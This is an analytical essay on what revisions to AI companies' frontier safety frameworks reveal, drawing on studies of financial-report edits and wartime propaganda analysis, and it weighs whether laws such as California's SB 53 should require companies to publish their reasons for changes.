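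Baxter, a maker of medical products, is one example of this. In its February 2010 report, Baxter mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often than the year before, and changed its warning about the pump from possible "additional charges" to "substantial additional charges". The share price didn't react. About two months later, newspapers reported that US regulators were tightening their rules on such pumps and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague, and the shares fell by more than 20%.

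The study is good evidence that companies reveal information when they edit routine documents, and that readers can overlook it for months. Changed wording also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies, so the effect was not limited to share prices. The effect on share prices was weaker when more investors downloaded both years' reports together, which suggests that few people had been comparing them.

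We should expect revisions to safety frameworks to reveal less than changes to US companies' financial reports. Companies have to file those reports on a fixed schedule, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves out bad news. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these lawsuits partly explain why 86% of the changes to the reports were negative. California's law, by contrast, doesn't require AI developers to revise their frameworks whenever they make a discovery.

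The researchers also averaged over thousands of companies. A gain of half a percentage point a month is valuable to an investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies, but it is very weak evidence about any one of them. A reader of safety frameworks has about a dozen companies to follow and usually wants to know about one model.

The study's prediction was also much less specific. It showed that companies with changed reports tended to do worse, not that a reader could work out which product would fail. Baxter's filing named the pump, but Cohen and colleagues chose that example knowing what had happened. The equivalent claim about safety frameworks, which nobody appears to have tested, would be that companies that rewrite a section tend to have more news in that area later.

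Cohen and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Nelson and Pritchard, which found that companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits changed their cautionary language more, but didn't remove it when the risk fell. If AI companies behave the same way, a warning that remains in a framework for years is poor evidence that the company is still worried.

### A test on wartime broadcasts

The closest precedent for inferring secrets from official texts comes from the Second World War, when analysts at a US government monitoring service studied German radio and press reports to work out what Germany's leaders believed and planned. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), Alexander George, who had been one of those analysts, compared their inferences with captured German documents, including the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*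 (1988), a memo by an analyst at the service's successor, George concluded that 81% of the inferences had been accurate.

The analysts reasoned backwards from the content of a broadcast to the goal of the propaganda, and from that goal to what the leaders must have expected or intended. Someone reading a safety framework does much the same when reasoning from a new threshold to its purpose, and from that purpose to what the company has seen.

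A CIA review of Alexander L. George's *Propaganda Analysis* describes one of the best inferences drawn from propaganda, which British analysts made about Germany's secret V-weapons. They assumed that German propagandists would not deliberately mislead their own public about an increase in Germany's power, so when the propagandists promised retaliation against Britain, the analysts concluded that Germany really did have some kind of new weapon. They also assumed that Goebbels would avoid making the promise too early, which helped them estimate when German leaders expected to use the weapon.

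The argument was strong because disappointing his own public would have hurt Goebbels. A reader can look for similar constraints on AI companies, such as the legal risk of misleading investors.

The American analysts did less well on the V-weapons, and they also missed signs of German concern about an Allied landing in North Africa. Nobody had briefed them to look for concern about that region, so they kept looking for worry about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Readers of frameworks could make the same error if they expect news about automated research and overlook a change in biology. George also discussed how a government might act without preparing the public, in which case its propaganda would contain no warning.

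The figure of 81% is encouraging, but it has no benchmark. An analyst who said every week that no offensive was coming would be right most weeks without any skill. The figure also covers only inferences that George could score, which may have been the clearer ones. George was also evaluating a group he had belonged to. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), he tried to codify the methods that had worked, but a method chosen because it succeeded needs to be tested on new cases.

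The analysts also worked in more favourable conditions than someone reading an AI company's website. They had a constant supply of broadcasts from media that a few leaders controlled and used to advance their policies. The CIA memo acknowledged that greater diversity of opinion in the Soviet media in the 1980s had called this approach into question. A safety framework reflects more influences than those broadcasts did, and a new version may appear only once or twice a year.

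A long record helped the analysts judge how unusual a statement was. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in its airspace. None of the previous 495 had led to retaliation, so an analyst could safely assume this one wouldn't either. In December 1978 analysts found that China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats China had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

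The 1978 case rests on a single precedent, and the memo's author had good reason to choose a success. Still, the contrast shows why the likelihood ratio depends on past usage. No AI company has published close to 496 versions of its framework, so readers often can't tell whether a phrase is routine.

Even the professionals grew cautious about the method. Terrazas (2021), in *Propanal*, a history of early American propaganda analysis, found that the monitoring service's later reports warned readers to test inferences drawn only from propaganda against other evidence before accepting them.

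### Recording predictions in advance

George could score the wartime analysts because they had written down their inferences before anyone could check them. Readers of safety frameworks mostly haven't done this, which is why the record so far depends so heavily on hindsight. A useful record takes only a few minutes per revision:

1. Keep a standing list of events that might happen at each company, with a deadline and a source that will settle each one. "OpenAI will make progress on automated research" is too vague. "By 30 June 2027, OpenAI will state in a system card that a model has reached Critical in AI self-improvement" is specific enough.
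2. Give each event a probability based on what is already public, including how often such events happen. Do this before reading the next revision.
3. When a revision appears, write down how likely its wording would be if the event were coming and how likely if it were not. List the other causes considered, such as a new law or a missed deadline.
4. Work out the new probability with Bayes' rule and publish both figures with the date. Someone who wants to keep a prediction private for now can publish a hash of the file, which will later prove that nobody has altered it.
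5. Do this for every revision, even the dull ones, and note any announcement that came without a revision.
6. When the deadline passes, score the old and new probabilities separately.

The last step is to check whether reading the revision helped. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a revision moved a reader from 20% to 71%. If the event happens, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.08. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.50. Over many revisions, the new probabilities should have a lower average score than the old ones. If they don't, the reader would have done at least as well by ignoring the revisions.

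Scoring should also account for the base rate. At the pace of autumn 2026, someone who predicted a new Google model within 30 days on ten occasions should expect to be right about nine times without reading anything. Five correct predictions out of ten would be far more impressive for events with a 22% base rate, since luck alone would produce at least five only about 5% of the time.

OpenAI's promised rewrite is a good place to start, because readers can record their probabilities before it appears. Past revisions can also help if someone who doesn't know what followed makes predictions from them, but a reader who follows only three companies will still collect evidence slowly. Several people could pool their records across all the companies that publish frameworks if they first agree on scoring rules.

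## Should companies publish their reasons?

People who study revisions spend much of their effort guessing why a company changed its text, though the company could tell them. California already requires large AI developers to justify some changes to their frameworks, New York will do so from January 2027, and the EU's code of practice also calls for reasons. But these rules have gaps, and they may not cover the documents that readers follow most closely.

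### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the law).

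The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't define "material modification". Dropping a capability threshold would surely count and fixing a typo would not, but lawyers could argue either way about a change like Anthropic's footnote on insiders. The law also doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, so a company might meet the requirement with one sentence.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A dishonest justification could therefore be illegal, even if the law allows one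 with little detail.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's rule on justifications almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act. The department might therefore be able to define what counts as a material change.

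Illinois has passed a similar law. Its rules on frameworks start on 1 January 2028 and, unlike the other two states' laws, require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A company that signs the EU's code of practice must keep a change log "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" for every update, however small, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

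The public may never see the reasons that the code requires. A company must give its full framework to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, within five business days of approving it. It only has to publish a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if made public.

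The AI Office also receives forecasts that readers of revisions would probably value more than a change log. For each risk with defined levels, the company must estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. Outsiders who study a new threshold are often trying to work out this forecast. The contents page of OpenAI's public summary of its framework lists no section for these estimates.

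Congress could override the state laws. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which could include California's and New York's. A House proposal in June would suspend such laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would override state laws and give the government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

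Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding a similar rule, US law would no longer require companies to explain their revisions.

### Which documents the rules cover

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI identifies the document as its framework under California's law. This suggests that OpenAI has to justify material changes to that document but not to its better-known Preparedness Framework, which it describes as its own approach. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents where regulation goes further or differs. California's law may therefore not have required Anthropic to justify any of the five versions of the policy it published in 2026.

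A regulator could disagree. California defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's promises in that document, though the complaint came three months before OpenAI named a different one. But the law requires each developer to publish "a frontier AI framework", so a company that has published one to comply can argue that its other documents don't count.

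The companies' own rules only partly fill this gap. Anthropic's deadline for publishing a new version is stricter than California's 30 days, but its change log only has to list the changes, not explain them.

Google's rule on when to review its framework closely follows the wording of the EU code, but Google gives no reason for the new levels in its change log for version 3.1. OpenAI's legal framework has a separate section on managing changes. In practice, all three companies have had wide discretion over how much to explain.

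### From one line to a full argument

They have used that discretion very differently, as these examples show.

| Revision | Published explanation | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Six brief entries | Why Google added two levels and deleted another |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | The new weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern" | What was wrong with the old one |
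| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | An argument that insiders add little to the main risks | Why Anthropic made the change that week |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | A case that the old definition handled badly | How close Anthropic was to the threshold |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | An introduction to the policy and a long blog post | Why Anthropic dropped some risks |

Version 3.0 is the best example of what reasons can add, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained the decision at length. Its main reason was competitive pressure.

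The blog post included information that readers couldn't have learned by comparing the two versions. Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

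People hope to infer something like this from revisions. A new threshold might have suggested that Anthropic's models were getting close to the old one. The post confirmed that this was true in some cases and added that better tests might not settle the question.

Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the safeguards for its higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, because it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. The strictest safeguards might have been impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached those higher levels, so readers learned that it expected the old promises to become a problem but didn't think they had yet.

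GovAI reported another reason. Crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This is a good reason to treat Anthropic's earlier borderline ratings with more caution, though it doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged any particular model.

Even this long explanation left gaps. The new policy no longer listed nuclear and radiological risks or mentioned cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for these removals in the policy and guessed that Anthropic now thought such risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An explanation would have been more useful to readers than another paragraph about competition. Six months later, Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates because of cybersecurity incidents.

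### GovAI's assessment and the critics

GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, was at first rather negative. They worried most about the loss of the promise to pause. Breaking such a promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They thought a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect.

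They became more positive after studying the details, partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version broadened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

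Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which might leave it behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that Anthropic would not follow.

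GovAI reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because the promise had seemed more binding than it was. Other critics argued that the promise really had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested. Both criticisms concern what the company had let people believe for more than two years. An explanation in 2026 could only correct that impression after the fact, and GovAI agreed that Anthropic should have corrected it earlier.

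Publishing the reason also let critics hold Anthropic to its own reasoning. GovAI argued that if no company can reasonably stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. GovAI could not have argued this so directly if Anthropic had deleted the promise without comment. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing anything in return.

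### Weakened commitments without clear reasons

Two months before version 3.0, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on each criterion, along with the quotations behind it, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

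The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
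| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores don't measure how close the companies are to disaster. Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with others that have had decades of practice. The peer ceiling is less open to this objection, because it includes only practices that at least one AI company has already adopted. The researchers also scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Scoring involved judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, is the first author of the earlier work on which they based their criteria.

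The researchers also found that some commitments "appear to have weakened over time, without clear justification". They examined revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker and how these changes affected the scores. They concluded that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless companies publish change logs and reasons.

Scoring can detect a weaker rule without the company's help. If a framework's score for pausing development drops from one version to the next, readers know to check that rule, even if the change log doesn't mention it. But they can't tell from the score why the company made the change.

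The study also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which limits how useful published reasons can be. If a company loosens a safeguard and explains that the remaining risk is acceptable, but has never defined "acceptable", outsiders can't check that explanation.

### The case for publishing reasons

Google's deletion of its second level for instrumental reasoning shows why it matters to distinguish adaptation from retreat. Google could have explained the deletion to readers in one sentence. A company can describe a retreat as an adaptation, but a later system card, an outside review or a former employee could contradict that claim.

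Published reasons would probably not have prevented either of the false alarms in 2026, because in both cases the company hadn't changed its framework and had nothing to explain. A complete, dated list of versions was enough to disprove the rumour about Anthropic. Reasons are more likely to stop readers from inventing a dramatic cause for a change they have correctly identified. Anthropic's admission that it had missed a deadline, for example, explained its longer interval between tests.

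The best argument for publishing reasons is probably that it makes companies accountable. A company that explains a change tells readers what would have to be true for the change to make sense. For example, Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise, so if its competitors adopt stricter safeguards, readers can ask it to do the same.

The law adds only a little pressure. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. For the smallest company the rule covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of its $500 million annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more.

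*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports mandatory transparency for a different reason. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If so, companies will have to revise their frameworks often, and their reasons for each change will matter more because regulators will have few fixed standards to compare the new text with.

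### The case against

Companies could object that an honest reason may contain a trade secret. If a company changes a threshold because a new training method has doubled its rate of progress, it can't fully explain the change without revealing that the method works. Anthropic had a similar concern in November, when it redacted evidence from METR's reviews because it thought the evidence could speed up other developers.

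A company can give a useful reason without describing its method. It could write that recent internal results had made the old threshold hard to apply. California's law allows companies to redact trade secrets but requires them to describe the kind of information they removed. The case against publishing reasons is stronger when competitors would benefit just from knowing that a result exists. Even a vague reason can reveal that something is possible, and competitors may then try harder to do it themselves.

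Published reasons could also help attackers. If a company explained that it had narrowed a security rule because its controls couldn't stop certain employees, a spy would know whom to recruit. A detailed reason for a new biological threshold might point to a promising route to a weapon. I give this objection the most weight because the harm could be severe and nobody can withdraw the information once it is public. But it applies to few of the revisions so far. Google's new glossary and Anthropic's definition of doubled progress needed no secrecy, and Anthropic published its reasons for the insider footnote without describing its defences in detail.

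Another objection is that companies will publish whatever explanation makes them look best. Suppose a company loosens a rule without comment, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that it did so to make room for a dangerous new model. If the company then blames its competitors, and would have done so whether or not it had such a model, then by Bayes' rule the reader's estimate should stay at 40%.

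Suppose the company instead points to something outsiders can check, such as a missed deadline in an earlier report. If companies without such a model can give a reason like this three times as often as companies with one, the probability that the company has one falls to 18%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a reason is useful to the extent that a company with something to hide would struggle to give it.

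A duty to explain could also discourage voluntary updates. A company might leave an outdated rule in place, write new rules so vaguely that it rarely needs to change them, or move its plans into a document that the duty doesn't cover. Companies can already do the last of these. Anthropic can edit its Frontier Safety Roadmap without issuing a new policy, and OpenAI has separate legal and voluntary frameworks.

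There is no good test of this effect yet. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in the first seven months after California's law took effect, but this is weak evidence that the law did no harm, because Anthropic treats that policy as voluntary and the duty to justify changes may not have applied to it. The rules also limit how long a company can avoid updating. California requires a yearly review, and the EU code requires signatories to update their frameworks "without undue delay" when an assessment shows they need to.

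### Middle courses

Companies don't have to choose between silence and full disclosure. The main alternatives differ in who learns the reason and when.

| Option | Who learns the reason | When | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full redline | Nobody, but everyone sees the change | At once | Readers still have to guess the cause |
| Private reasons | A regulator | Within days | The public can't check them |
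| Delayed publication | Everyone | After weeks or months | It may come too late to be a warning |
| Outside review | A reviewer, who reports publicly | Depends on the review | Few organisations can do it |

Publishing a redline takes a company almost no extra work, since its staff presumably compare drafts anyway, and it reveals no secrets that the new text doesn't already contain. METR published the August and November 2025 versions of its example framework side by side, with a key that distinguishes passages based on the EU code, California's law or neither. If companies labelled their own changes this way, readers could set aside wording adopted because of the law and focus on the rest.

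Companies can better protect trade secrets and security by giving their reasons to a regulator privately than by publishing them. The EU code already provides for this through the AI Office. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. California doesn't require companies to explain framework revisions privately, but it could collect those explanations through the same channel.

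This option depends on the regulator having enough staff to use what it receives. When the EU code came out in 2025, the experts who had led drafting of its safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI. An understaffed regulator might not notice when a company's reasons conflict with its public statements.

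Delayed publication suits information that is sensitive only for a while, such as the existence of a model the company will soon announce. The EU code has a similar rule under which a company can normally delay publishing outside evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days, unless publishing them would materially increase the risk.

Even a short delay would have made some past explanations much less useful. If Anthropic had taken 30 days to explain its insider footnote, readers would have learned the reason on 13 June 2025, three weeks after it released Claude Opus 4. With the same delay, the explanation for version 3.4 would have appeared on 7 August 2026, only a week before the risk report that used the new threshold.

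An outside reviewer can see the unredacted evidence and tell the public whether the company's account is fair without revealing the secrets. METR did this with Anthropic's risk report in November, when it suggested a more informative description of the company's private estimate. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must appoint reviewers who know AI safety research and have no major conflicts of interest. Their job includes judging whether redactions materially change a report's conclusions. But the policy requires these reviews only in limited cases and, as GovAI describes them, they don't cover the reasons for revising the policy.

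Anthropic has argued that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, may also increase demand for outside reviewers. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework won't necessarily ask why the company changed it.

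A company could combine several of these measures with little more work than a blog post takes. It could publish a redline on the day of the revision, label the passages that the law requires and give a short reason for each changed threshold or safeguard. It could send any sensitive details to a regulator or reviewer. OpenAI could do all of this for its promised rewrite, whether or not California's law applies to the Preparedness Framework.
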